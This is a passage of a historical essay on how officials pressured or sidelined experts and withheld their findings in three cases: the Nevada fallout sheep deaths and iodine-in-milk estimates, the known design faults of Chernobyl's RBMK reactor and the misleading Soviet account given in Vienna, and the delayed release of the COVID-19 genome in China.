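In the spring of 1953 the Commission exploded eleven nuclear devices in Nevada. Two of the tests, "Nancy" on 24 March and "Harry" on 19 May, dropped fallout on land where ranchers from Cedar City, Utah, were grazing 11,710 sheep. About 1,420 ewes and 2,970 new lambs died that spring and summer.

The veterinarians sent by the Commission and the Public Health Service could examine only surviving animals because the ranchers had already destroyed the carcasses. Robert Veenstra, an Army veterinarian, reported in June that radiation was "at least a contributing factor". Robert Thompsett, who ran a pet hospital at Los Alamos under a Commission contract, agreed. The sores he had seen looked just like the radiation burns on cattle near the first atomic test in 1945.

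On 27 October investigators and officials met at Los Alamos. Utah State Archives' *Downwind in Utah* (2015) records that Dunning, the Commission official acting as secretary, drafted a short statement that most of the evidence was against fallout as the cause of the sheep deaths. Everyone present signed it, although the veterinarians still had objections. On 6 January 1954 the Commission told the press it was "evident" that radioactivity had not killed the sheep.

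The ranchers sued in 1955 and lost in 1956. The judge, Sherman Christensen, found that the government had been careless in monitoring the tests, but he accepted its experts' account of what killed the sheep. He reheard the case after congressional hearings in 1979 revealed secret papers. Christensen (1982), in *Bulloch v. United States*, ruled that the government had won the first case by committing fraud on his court.

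The papers show how an agency can press a dissenting expert to change his opinion without threatening him. In March 1955 Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian helping the government's lawyers, wrote to Veenstra that the ranchers were about to sue. He supplied new dose figures, wondered whether Veenstra had changed his mind, and said he did not want to go to court "divided within our own Corps". He then visited Veenstra for three hours. On 7 April Veenstra wrote a letter defending his opinion, which he marked as not sent, and another abandoning that opinion. Trum sent Thompsett a "model letter" retracting his findings, and Thompsett signed it with minor changes.

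When the ranchers' lawyers asked whether anyone in the investigation had disagreed with the report, the government answered that it knew of nobody who "now" disagreed. Christensen found that even this answer was untrue. Veenstra did testify at the 1956 trial that he saw a link with radiation, but the judge remembered his testimony as unimpressive.

Trum asked only people whose conclusions could hurt the government to reconsider, although he did send them new data, which can change an honest expert's mind. Someone else wrote the letter that Thompsett signed, which is usually unnecessary when a scientist has changed his own mind. Thompsett's contract with the Commission also gave him a reason to sign.

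The size of the dose mattered as much as the opinions. The Commission maintained that the sheep could not have received more than 5 roentgens of external radiation, but Christensen thought the Commission's own staff report implied 30 to 100. The report gave readings of up to 4 milliroentgens an hour on the backs of surviving sheep but omitted that they were taken 26 days after the exposure. Fallout weakens quickly, roughly in proportion to *t*^−1.2, where *t* is the time since the explosion. If the same dust had stayed on the wool for all 26 days, a reading of 4 milliroentgens an hour at the end would mean about 460 at 12 hours, and a total skin dose of about 27 roentgens from then on. If some of the dust had fallen off, the true figure would be higher.

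Christensen also criticised the government for withholding a 1952 report on sheep at Hanford, the Commission's plutonium works. Leo Bustad had fed ewes there radioactive iodine and found stillborn lambs, lambs half the normal weight, and mothers with too little milk. A Public Health Service veterinarian had described almost the same signs in Utah. This doesn't prove that fallout caused the signs in Utah. Starving ewes can also have small, weak lambs, and six of Bustad's ewes had eaten 240 microcuries of radioactive iodine every day for 450 days.

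The appeals court reversed the ruling, with two judges dissenting. In *Bulloch v. United States*, Seth (1985) held that the ranchers already had the same data in 1956 and had chosen how to use it. He wrote that the Hanford results were already public and that the Utah ewes, unlike Bustad's, had normal thyroids. Experts had blamed cold weather, poor grazing and disease. Seth also said nobody had presented evidence of harm to horses with the sheep, although Thompsett had described burns on horses from one Utah family in his original report.

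It is still uncertain whether fallout killed the sheep, because nobody kept the carcasses or measured what the animals ate. Harold Knapp, a former Commission analyst, concluded in 1979 that it clearly had. Two scientists from government-funded laboratories accepted his formula but disputed the values he put into it, and they calculated doses too low to have killed the sheep. It is much clearer that officials tried to change the veterinarians' reports. The government's witnesses all denied it, but Trum's letters and Thompsett's copied retraction are strong evidence.

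### Knapp and the milk of St. George

Knapp had made a more important finding while working in the Commission's own fallout branch. For years its monitors had mainly measured gamma rays from outside the body. But cows eat iodine-131 that has fallen on grass and pass it into their milk, and it collects in the thyroid glands of children who drink the milk. Knapp's early report on the subject, catalogued as *Harold Knapp memorandum to Charles L. Dunham, September 13, 1962*, was for official use only.

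In March 1963 Knapp (1963), in *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products*, used milk and gamma measurements from the 1962 tests to work out how much iodine a given gamma reading implied. He estimated the dose to the thyroid, in rads, as

dose = 1.71 × 10⁻⁴ × L·T·f·I₀ / M

*L* is the number of litres of milk drunk per day, and *T* is the number of days the iodine in the milk takes to halve. *f* is the fraction of swallowed iodine that reaches the thyroid, *M* is the weight of the thyroid in grams, and *I₀* is the starting level in the milk, in picocuries per litre. An infant who drank a litre a day, with a 2-gram thyroid and *f* = 0.3, would receive 34 rads from milk that peaked at 200,000 picocuries per litre. An adult's thyroid weighs roughly ten times as much, so the same milk would give an adult about a tenth of that dose.

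Knapp then applied the method to the "Harry" test. Monitors near St. George, Utah, measured 16 milliroentgens an hour 36 hours after the explosion, equivalent to about 27 at 24 hours. From this he calculated that the thyroids of local infants had received 76 to 380 rads. His own conversion factors give 97 to 486, and a revised version of his paper that June gave 120 to 440. He thought an infant's thyroid could receive 50 to 250 times as much radiation from milk as from gamma rays outside the body.

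Knapp also found that the milk monitoring was poor. After one 1962 test, official monitors measured at most 9,000 picocuries per litre, but he saw evidence of 200,000 or more in places east of Salt Lake City. After two other tests, the monitors did not sample milk soon enough, or in enough places, to detect such levels.

Gordon Dunning, of the Commission's safety staff, wrote a memorandum criticising the revised paper, and his superior, Woodruff (1963), endorsed all of it in *Comments on "Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids"*. The Commission set up a special review committee of five scientists. By 27 June, when Knapp (1963) replied to his critics, he was writing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a military research organisation at the Pentagon. One of the reviewers, the physician and chemist John Gofman, later recalled that officials had wanted to stop the paper and that the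 committee had recommended publishing it. The Commission issued the paper as a technical report, and Congress printed it in the record of its fallout hearings that August. A note in *Nature*, *Iodine-131 Fallout in Milk*, soon extended Knapp's work.

Knapp did not lower his estimate in response to the objections, and it has held up fairly well. A University of Utah study published in 1993 reconstructed thyroid doses for people who had been children in the region. The Utah children averaged about 17 rads, but the highest individual dose was around 460. Children with higher doses also had more thyroid tumours, though the study included only 19 tumours. *Internal Dose Estimates from Global Fallout* attributes most of the American dose from the Nevada tests to iodine-131. In 1999, the government estimated that this iodine would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers across the country,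 most of them not fatal.

The Commission's main failure was not looking for iodine in milk in the early 1950s. By 1963 the iodine from the 1953 "Harry" test had long since decayed, and a warning could no longer help the children who had drunk the milk.

### Gofman and Tamplin

The Commission chose Gofman in 1963 to start a biomedical programme at its Livermore weapons laboratory in California. He and his colleague Arthur Tamplin clashed with the Commission in 1969, after the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout had killed about 400,000 American infants. Tamplin found this figure far too high, but still estimated about 4,000 deaths. Commission officials urged him to publish his criticism of Sternglass without his own estimate, and he refused.

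That October Gofman and Tamplin criticised the official radiation limit, which allowed the general population an average of 0.17 rads a year. They calculated that if every American received that dose, there would eventually be about 16,000 extra cases of cancer and leukaemia a year. They soon raised their estimate to 32,000 deaths a year. The Commission objected, correctly, that nuclear power gave the public only a tiny fraction of the permitted dose. Gofman and Tamplin replied that nuclear power could then operate under a much lower limit.

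Their calculation is easy to repeat. If 200 million people each receive 0.0017 sieverts a year (for gamma rays, a sievert is about 100 rads), the collective dose is 340,000 person-sieverts a year. The current international estimate is roughly one fatal cancer per 20 person-sieverts.

| Estimate for the whole population at 0.17 rads a year | Extra cancers a year |
|---|---|
| Gofman and Tamplin, 1969 | about 16,000 cases |
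| Gofman and Tamplin, 1970 | about 32,000 deaths |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1972 | 3,000 to 15,000 deaths, most likely 6,000 |
| Current international risk factor | about 17,000 deaths |

Their second figure was about double what today's standard gives, while the Academy's best estimate was a little over a third of it. All four are based on the assumption, which Sakharov also made, that harm stays proportional to dose even at very low levels.

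Gofman and Tamplin reported that Tamplin lost most of his dozen or so staff in 1970, and that the Commission later withdrew funding for Gofman's chromosome research. Gofman left Livermore in 1973. In *Suppression Stories*, Martin counts this as one case in a worldwide pattern of attacks on nuclear critics. The laboratory denied that it was punishing either man, and it was cutting budgets at the time. The order of events points to reprisal, but it is hard to say how much of the loss was punishment without figures for comparable Livermore groups that had not criticised the Commission.

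The pressure did not change what the two men reported, and they spoke and published more after it began. In 1971 the Commission proposed keeping nearby residents' radiation exposure from ordinary power reactors to about a hundredth of the old limit.

### The Commission's reasons

Officials had serious reasons for wanting the tests to continue. They opened the Nevada site in the first winter of the Korean War because the Pacific islands were slow to reach and might become unsafe. Even Christensen found no personal gain or central conspiracy in the sheep case. He thought the officials wanted to protect a testing programme they considered vital to the country.

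The science of low doses was also unsettled, so a Commission scientist could doubt Knapp's warnings in good faith. Some experts believed that the body repaired small amounts of damage completely, while others assumed that every dose carried some risk. It was unclear whether iodine-131 caused as much thyroid cancer as the same dose of X-rays. *Pathological Effects of Thyroid Irradiation*, by a National Academy of Sciences panel, revisited a subject that official reports had covered in 1961 and 1962, because enough new evidence had appeared.

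But officials also judged research by the trouble it might cause. In 1965 the Public Health Service planned to examine the teeth and thyroids of some 2,000 schoolchildren in southern Utah. Dunning (1965), in *PHS Studies in Utah*, complained of "fallacies" in the plan, and he had a point, since the planners had not yet settled on a comparison group. Yet he told his superiors that he and the director of biology had discussed whether to stop the Health Service. They decided that trying "might do more harm than good to the Commission". Dunning instead suggested to a Health Service official that there were better reasons than fallout for doing the study, and hoped to avert a "fallout scare". He would hardly have considered stopping a study with the same flaws if it had promised to reassure people.

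### Channels outside the Commission

Linus Pauling, whose estimate of the harm from carbon-14 resembled Sakharov's, did not depend on the Commission for his job. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The petition showed that many scientists shared his worry, but it added no new measurements. The government still had ways to pressure him. The State Department had refused him a passport earlier in the decade, and in 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped collect the signatures. He refused to name them and was not imprisoned.

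In 1958 a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. Laboratory staff measured the teeth for strontium-90, a fallout product that the body stores in teeth and bones much as it stores calcium. Over twelve years the committee gathered about 300,000 teeth and found that strontium levels rose and fell with the bomb tests. The Commission could classify its own monitoring records, but not the teeth that families sent in. Because the survey measured exposure and not illness, it could not show how many children would fall sick.

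The St. Louis committee also independently estimated that the "Harry" test had given infants in St. George 100 to 700 rads from iodine. A University of Utah scientist, using a method he considered less reliable, estimated 68 rads. Both figures overlapped with or came close to Knapp's range, which made it harder to dismiss him as one mistaken employee. All three estimates still depended partly on the government's measurements from 1953.

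The joint congressional committee that supervised the Commission generally supported nuclear development, but its public hearings put rival estimates on the record. In 1979 other committees obtained documents that the ranchers' lawyers had never seen. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests* quotes a House subcommittee's later conclusion that the Commission had "knowingly disregarded and suppressed evidence" about the sheep.

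These channels worked best when critics could make their own measurements or had an employer the Commission did not fund. The ranchers had neither advantage and needed the agency's files to prove their case against it. In 1990 Congress agreed to compensate people who had developed certain cancers after living downwind of the tests. According to Deseret News' *Justice Still Eludes Sheep Ranchers* (1990), the House Judiciary Committee removed compensation for the sheep.

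## Chernobyl and the known faults of its reactor

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 had two serious design faults, and its designers knew about both. That summer the Soviet government told foreign experts about only one of them. The experts put most of the blame on the operators and did not correct their account for six years.

Chernobyl's four reactors were RBMKs, a type that only the Soviet Union built. The fullest account of their faults is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the agency's head, wrote it and attached the report of a Soviet commission under Nikolai Steinberg. Steinberg was an engineer who had led the restart of Chernobyl's surviving reactors and then joined the state nuclear inspectorate.

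### How steam and control rods could raise the power

Slow neutrons split uranium nuclei much more readily than fast ones. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, while the cooling water mainly acts as an absorber, capturing some of them. If the power rises, more of the water boils. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so the chain reaction speeds up and boils still more water. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and a reactor with this feedback has a positive void coefficient. In most other water-cooled reactors, the water also slows the neutrons, so the reaction dies down when the water boils.

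Physicists measure the void effect in units of β, the small share of neutrons that appear with a delay, often of several seconds. While surplus reactivity stays below 1β, the chain reaction depends on these late neutrons and grows slowly enough to control. Above 1β, power can multiply within a fraction of a second. At Chernobyl's second reactor, the measured void effect was −0.38β with fresh fuel and +5.3β once the fuel had burned and staff had removed most of the extra absorbers. The designers' safety analysis had assumed that an RBMK would shut itself down if it lost all its water, but later calculations, the earliest from 1980, gave a surplus of 5β.

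The other fault was in the control rods. Each rod had a neutron absorber above and graphite below, which kept water out of the channel when operators raised the absorber. The core was 7 metres high but the graphite was only about 4.5 metres long, so a fully raised rod had 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod started to move down, the graphite pushed this water out. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to fill the gap, and the whole rod took 18 seconds to go in.

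The rod effect became dangerous when operators had raised nearly all of the 211 rods. They tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of rods' worth of absorber still in the core. A low margin also made the void effect stronger. Steinberg's commission cited calculations that with a margin of 7 rods, an emergency shutdown would increase reactivity for its first eight seconds.

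On the night of the accident, the crew was testing whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running. The reactivity margin was equivalent to about 8 control rods, and the reactor was producing 200 megawatts of heat, 6% of full power. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40. Three seconds later, alarms signalled a rapid rise in power, and the surge soon destroyed the reactor. INSAG considers the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" but accepts that nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

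### The Leningrad accident of 1975

Physicists began measuring the void effect in 1973, when the first RBMK started up near Leningrad. On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel in that reactor failed, and radioactivity escaped. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect.

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Soviet nuclear weapons programme and was responsible for the RBMK's design, then set up its own commission. In May 1976 this commission called for urgent work on how steam affected the reaction. It also recorded the view of the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, that the RBMK needed an additional, faster shutdown system. Steinberg's commission concluded that these specialists had understood that the design was at fault. The historian Yusov (2024), in *Аварія на Ленінградській АЕС (1975) у контексті передумов Чорнобиля* ("The accident at the Leningrad nuclear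 plant (1975) in the context of Chernobyl's preconditions"), gives a control engineer, Mikhail Karrask, a key role in causing the Leningrad accident. Both explanations, faulty design and operator error, could be right, since the crew had been running the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods.

The ministry switched to richer fuel and added automatic controls, but did not install the faster shutdown system. It required plants to shut down if the margin fell to 15 rods, and to get their chief engineer's permission to run with fewer than 26. Nobody told the operators why the limit mattered so much. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who ran the 1986 test, later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff at Chernobyl thought it was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. A Soviet court had convicted him over the accident, so he had a reason to claim ignorance,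 but the written procedures gave the same explanation and INSAG accepted the point. Operators also could not easily monitor the margin, because the computer that calculated it was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

### The rod tests of 1983

In November and December 1983, physicists measured the rod effect while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's fourth, which later exploded. The Chernobyl power station's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, confirms the measurement there.

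The Kurchatov Institute wrote on 23 December that the effect was extremely dangerous. It described a reactor that drops to half power and loses margin as neutron-absorbing xenon builds up in the fuel. An emergency shutdown might then speed up the reaction. The institute expected further analysis to reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, limiting the number of rods that operators could fully raise.

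The reactor's design institute, NIKIET (1984), reported in a letter of 2 February that manual control rods added to the reaction over the first 1.5 metres of their travel. It told all the RBMK plants that it intended to allow no more than 150 fully raised rods. This limit would have been too weak, since Steinberg's commission calculated that it permitted a margin of only 3 to 5 rods. The operating instructions never included the limit, and NIKIET did not change the rods.

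| Evidence | Who knew | Who else heard | What operators did not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leningrad accident, 1975 | The ministry's commission, designers, Kurchatov Institute | Plants received new limits on the margin | That the design had contributed |
| NIKIET study, 1980 | Designers | Specialists preparing the safety analysis for new reactors at Chernobyl | That a low margin strengthened the void effect |
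| Rod tests, 1983 | The start-up teams, designers, Kurchatov Institute | All RBMK plants, through NIKIET | That the shutdown button could raise the power |

Somebody at Chernobyl presumably saw the test results or NIKIET's warning, but Steinberg's commission found that the operators were unaware of the danger. Some of the failure to inform them therefore lay within the plants.

The designers may have known about the rod effect even earlier. The commission mentions that in February 1977 NIKIET proposed offsetting it by inserting a set of shorter rods from below during a shutdown. Most RBMK plants, including Chernobyl's fourth reactor, never adopted the proposal.

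### Threats and other reasons for silence

There is little direct evidence that anyone threatened the people who knew of the reactor's faults. Russian Life's *Chernobyl* (2016) quotes the historian David Marples, who wrote that several Kurchatov Institute scientists expressed concern about the RBMK in the early 1970s and that at least one official lost his job for trying to draw attention to its defects. The passage does not name the official, so the case is hard to check. But nothing suggests that anyone suffered for writing the frank documents of 1976, 1983 and 1984. The KGB also sent warnings. Samoylov (1983), a KGB lieutenant colonel, called the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants the most dangerous in the country, although his reason was that their design left no room for a protective outer shell.

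Specialists could warn one another and their superiors about the RBMK, much as the bomb physicists had been able to warn Khrushchev in 1954, but they struggled to get anyone to act on their warnings.

Production targets explain much of this. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the government wanted nuclear power so it could export more Siberian oil and gas. Soviet factories could not mass-produce the steel vessels for the rival pressurised-water reactor but could easily make parts for RBMKs. The same priority shaped the shutdown system. In its design document, NIKIET rejected a rapid shutdown for most emergencies because the electricity grid could not suddenly lose a large plant.

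According to the IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, Chernobyl's fourth reactor started before the end of 1983 to meet an energy target, and its builders bypassed some of the commissioning tests. The test that ended in the explosion should have been done before the reactor entered service. The IChemE article also retells the Soviet engineer Grigori Medvedev's story of a construction manager who told ministers in 1986 that a deadline at another nuclear plant was unrealistic. They sidelined him, and he muttered, "We lie and teach others to lie." This was a mild form of state pressure, and it concerned a timetable rather than a reactor fault.

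Compartmentalization kept warnings from the people who needed them, as it had in Beria's bomb project. One ministry designed the RBMK and another operated most of the plants. According to the commission, the nuclear safety inspectorate was part of the design ministry until 1984, so inspectors and designers answered to the same minister. Steinberg thinks the design ministry's achievements and freedom from outside criticism made it arrogant.

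Secrecy did similar damage. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a blog post, counts at least thirteen serious accidents at Soviet power reactors before Chernobyl and claims that the authorities hid them even from the industry's own managers and operators. INSAG confirmed the most important case: Chernobyl's staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident. Officials would name a manufacturing defect as the cause, but not a design fault. Because what they kept secret depended on the finding, the secrecy was a form of pressure as well as ordinary confidentiality.

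Honest error also contributed. INSAG found a widespread belief that the conditions in which the rod effect mattered would never occur. Soviet computers were poor, and adequate three-dimensional models of the reactor became available only shortly before the accident. The designers had measured the rod effect but had not calculated how much harm it could do. Production targets and the division between ministries therefore explain the operators' ignorance better than fear does. Fear may have stopped specialists from persisting after their first letters had no effect, but no document shows this.

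### What Soviet leaders knew before the Vienna meeting

At least one specialist recognised the rod effect within days of the explosion. V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research group on the safety of RBMK plants, wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Alexandrov, on 1 May 1986 and to the country's leaders on 9 May. He attributed the accident to the rods and the void coefficient, and "not to the actions of the operating personnel".

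Alexandrov chaired the council that reviewed the evidence on 2 and 17 June. He had an obvious conflict of interest, because his institute had supervised the scientific work on the reactor. By then a group of experts from the energy ministry had also pointed to the rods. According to Steinberg's commission, the council paid too little attention to calculations of this kind and reduced the causes to staff mistakes.

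The country's leaders nevertheless heard about both faults. *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), the working notes of a meeting on 3 July, records the opening report by Boris Shcherbina, the deputy prime minister who led the government's investigation. He said that the void effect was twice as strong as the design had projected and that the rods could make it worse as they began to enter the core. Experts had warned him that foreign inspectors would "ostracize" the RBMK. In that report he still called the operators' mistakes the main cause, which does not fit Steinberg's later claim that the Politburo had emphasised the designers' errors.

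### What the delegation said in Vienna

Seven weeks later, from 25 to 29 August, a Soviet delegation explained the accident to foreign experts at the IAEA in Vienna. Valery Legasov, a chemist and Alexandrov's deputy at the Kurchatov Institute, led the delegation. Its written account, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, 1986), begins by saying that its material came from the government commission's conclusions.

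The Soviet report was frank about the void effect. In the Los Angeles Times article *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, a senior analyst associated with the IAEA called the effect the cause of the accident. An American delegate told the newspaper in 1986 that Western regulators would "absolutely not" accept such a feature.

The delegation misled its audience about the control rods. It said the operators had raised too many of them, which left the shutdown system too weak to stop the surge. It did not mention that the rods could add to the surge, though the Politburo had heard this in July. It also assured the audience that the large number of rods made up for their slow speed.

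The report for Vienna named "an extremely improbable combination" of violations by the staff as the prime cause of the accident. The Kurchatov Institute used nearly the same words in an internal report dated 30 October 1986, but added that these violations had exposed deficiencies in the reactor and its control rods. The internal report also identified the rod effect as the only explanation that fitted the data.

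No known document shows who decided to leave the rods out. Steinberg assumes that the design ministry persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation. This is plausible, but the Kurchatov Institute had its own reputation to protect, so Legasov might have omitted the rods without any order. Steinberg also says that Armen Abagyan, who directed the energy ministry's institute for nuclear plant operation, did not hide his contrary view at the August meeting. If he told foreign experts about the rods there, it did not change their report. According to INSAG, the Soviet side first acknowledged the rod effect at another Vienna conference, in the autumn of 1987.

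Legasov taped his recollections before he killed himself in April 1988. He recalled how hard it was, on the day of the accident, to find someone at his institute who knew the reactor, until he reached Alexander Kalugin, the head of the institute's RBMK department. The tapes are useful for such details, and they suggest how much Legasov, a chemist, depended on the reactor specialists. They are weaker evidence of why he said what he did in Vienna, because he was looking back on his own conduct after the official account had been criticized. Many readers also know the tapes only through transcripts and translations of uneven quality.

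The HBO drama *Chernobyl* (2019) is not evidence on this point, because it shows Legasov exposing the rod fault at the operators' trial in 1987, which the real Legasov did not attend. Kalugin described both faults in a Soviet science magazine in 1990.

### From INSAG-1 to INSAG-7

INSAG had little time to examine the Soviet account. The IAEA's governing board wanted the results before its September meetings, according to the director general's report on the review meeting. *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting*, by John Gittus of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, describes a crowded opening session, with television crews present and the audience split between two rooms. INSAG members and the Soviet experts then jointly wrote the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, which the IAEA describes as an "agreed report".

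INSAG later admitted that it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and "made no attempt to generate alternative scenarios". It had warned in 1986 that some details would probably turn out to be wrong. The main changes in INSAG-7 were these:

| Subject | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Operators' violations, which the void effect turned into a disaster | Design faults, together with bad operation and weak regulation |
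| Shutdown rods | Too slow | Also able to increase the power |
| Running below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Fall in power to 30 megawatts before the test | Operator error | Cause unknown, perhaps a control system fault |
| Disconnecting the emergency cooling | A violation | Permissible with the chief engineer's approval, and irrelevant to the explosion |
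| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Removed a signal that would have saved the reactor | Normal procedure at low power; the signal might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Automatic shutdown for low water in the steam drums | Operators disabled it | They did not, and it would not have mattered |
| Running with too low a margin | A violation | Still a violation, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

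Steinberg's commission judged the operators more harshly than INSAG did for disconnecting the emergency cooling system. It counted the disconnection as a violation, although it found that one section of the instructions required the system to be ready while another document let the chief engineer switch off its automatic start.

The correction about the 700-megawatt rule is the most revealing. INSAG had relied on what Soviet experts told its members in the week after the Vienna meeting. But on 3 July Shcherbina had described a 700-megawatt limit to the Politburo as a new regulation. The experts may have been describing the rules as they stood in August, and INSAG may have assumed that these already applied in April. Or the experts may have misled INSAG deliberately. Either way, INSAG accused the operators of breaking a rule that did not exist at the time, and could have learned this by reading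 the instructions in force on the night of the accident.

INSAG still faulted the operators, calling their critical actions "most ill judged". They had started the test at 200 megawatts when the plan required at least 700, and had changed the procedure on the spot when they could not restore the power. INSAG also said explicitly that it was not retracting INSAG-1 as a whole.

### Reviewers who relied on one source

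Foreign analysts worked out the rod effect fairly quickly, partly because the delegation had been open about other things. It had provided data on the positions of the rods and the distribution of power just before the explosion. Much of the power was coming from the top and bottom of the core, where the fuel had burned less, so the void effect should have been weaker than the Soviet explanation required. Some analysts could not reproduce the surge from the void effect alone, so they looked for another cause and identified the rods.

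INSAG could not work out by calculation which rules had applied in April 1986 or whether anyone had seen the rod effect before, so it depended on the Soviet delegation for both. More foreign experts would not have helped, because they would have read the same Soviet report. Investigators of the origins of COVID-19 later had a similar problem with Chinese laboratory records.

The operators had the strongest reason to contradict the delegation, and the state was prosecuting them. Dyatlov wrote in a 1995 article for Nuclear Engineering International that he had sent the IAEA's director general a letter in 1987 disputing a claim about the cooling water. That same year, a Soviet court sentenced him to ten years in prison, of which he served three. INSAG eventually cited him on the unexplained fall in power before the test.

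Other records became available only as Soviet controls weakened. In 1989 Steinberg told the head of the nuclear inspectorate, his superior, that he and his colleagues had evidence against the Vienna account. The head warned him of political consequences but agreed to an inquiry, which began in February 1990. NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to hand over the reactor's recorded data, and the commission could not see the operators' logs. The commission got both from the criminal case after the deputy chairman of the Soviet Supreme Court let it examine the evidence, which was still radioactive, in a separate room. In 1991 the parliamentarian Alla Yaroshinskaya secretly copied Politburo papers on the accident, according to her account published by the National Security Archive.

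INSAG-7 contains Steinberg's report and a second Soviet report, whose authors came from the institutes that had designed and supervised the RBMK. *Three Decades after Chernobyl* finds that the two reports together give a completely different picture of the accident from INSAG-1. Steinberg had worked at Chernobyl and might have favoured its staff, but he considers the two reports' conclusions essentially the same, which makes bias on his part a poor explanation for his findings.

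The correction reached far fewer people than the original story. Steinberg recalled that INSAG-7 circulated mainly among specialists while the press ignored it. A European Nuclear Society fact file from 2006 still attributed the accident to a crew that had switched off safety systems for a test.

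## Chinese laboratories and the first reports of COVID-19

The Chinese laboratories that identified the virus behind COVID-19 had days to give a warning, whereas the designers of Chernobyl's reactor had years to warn its operators. The laboratories worked quickly and often told their superiors what they had found, but the public waited about two weeks for the virus's genetic sequence and longer for a clear warning that it spread between people. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic killed at least 20 million people. Nobody has established how it began, partly because outside investigators have not seen the records they asked for.

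### Who had the sequence, and when

In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan sent samples from patients with unexplained pneumonia to commercial laboratories. The Chinese business magazine Caixin reconstructed what happened next in *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020). By 27 December a Guangzhou company, Vision Medicals, had most of the genome of a new coronavirus from one patient's sample. The virus closely resembled the one that causes SARS, which killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. The company telephoned the patient's doctor instead of sending the usual written result. It also shared its data with the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, a state body, and its executives went to Wuhan to talk to hospital and disease control officials.

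*China Confronts COVID-19* (Kang, 2021), a collection of Associated Press investigations based on interviews, internal documents and recordings, gives the dates for the state laboratories. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, made the first public release of the virus's genome on 11 January.

| Laboratory | Had the sequence by | Days until 11 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Medicals (most of the genome) | 27 December | 15 |
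| BGI, a large genomics company | 29 December | 13 |
| Wuhan Institute of Virology | 2 January | 9 |
| Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 3 January | 8 |
| Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences | 5 January | 6 |
| Zhang's team | 5 January | 6 |

By Kang's dates, the third state laboratory to decode the genome finished just after midnight on 5 January, six days before Zhang's release and seven days before the state laboratories published their sequences. Kang writes that China held back the genome for more than a week after all three had decoded it, which is longer than his dates show.

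Scientists had tried to share the sequence earlier. Documents released by a US House committee in 2024 show that a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences submitted a nearly complete genome to GenBank, the US government's public database, on 28 December. GenBank's staff asked for missing technical details, received no answer and dropped the submission in January. Zhang submitted his own sequence to GenBank on 5 January, but it had to await review, so the Chinese government did not cause all of the delay.

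Scientists also shared news informally. In Caixin's *Exclusive Q&A with Hong Kong's Yuen Kwok-yung* (2020), Yuen, a microbiologist, says mainland researchers told him in late December 2019 that they suspected a SARS-like virus. He helped persuade Hong Kong to start its emergency response on 4 January, a week before anyone published the virus's genome.

Countries without such contacts had to wait for a sequence to be published. On 8 January officials at a Thai airport stopped a sick traveller from Wuhan. By the next day the virologist Supaporn Wacharapluesadee had part of the virus's sequence, but she could not show that it was the Wuhan virus because there was no public sequence to compare it with. After Zhang released his sequence, she found a 100% match. Kang reports that about 600 people caught the virus during the week in which the state laboratories had complete sequences but had not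 published them, roughly tripling the total number of infections.

### The notice of 3 January and Zhang's laboratory

The first known order to laboratories came on 1 January, when an official of Hubei's provincial health commission telephoned a genomics company and told it to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those it had. An employee described the call to Caixin anonymously.

Two days later the National Health Commission in Beijing sent a confidential notice to laboratories across the country. It forbade them to publish anything about the disease without permission, and told them to destroy their samples or hand them to designated institutions, which it did not name. Commission officials later said they wanted to keep laboratories safe, and had asked four state laboratories to sequence the virus at the same time so that the results would be reliable. Both concerns were real, since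 Chinese law already required approval for experiments on dangerous new viruses, and some Chinese scientists had wrongly blamed SARS on chlamydia in 2003. But handling samples safely did not require laboratories to withhold the sequence, which is only text, and three state laboratories had decoded the virus by 5 January.

Professional rivalry may also have contributed. Several people told Kang that researchers at the Chinese CDC, which promotes staff for papers in prestigious journals, wanted to publish first. They also said the agency insisted on checking the findings of Shi Zhengli, the coronavirus specialist at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, before she could release them.

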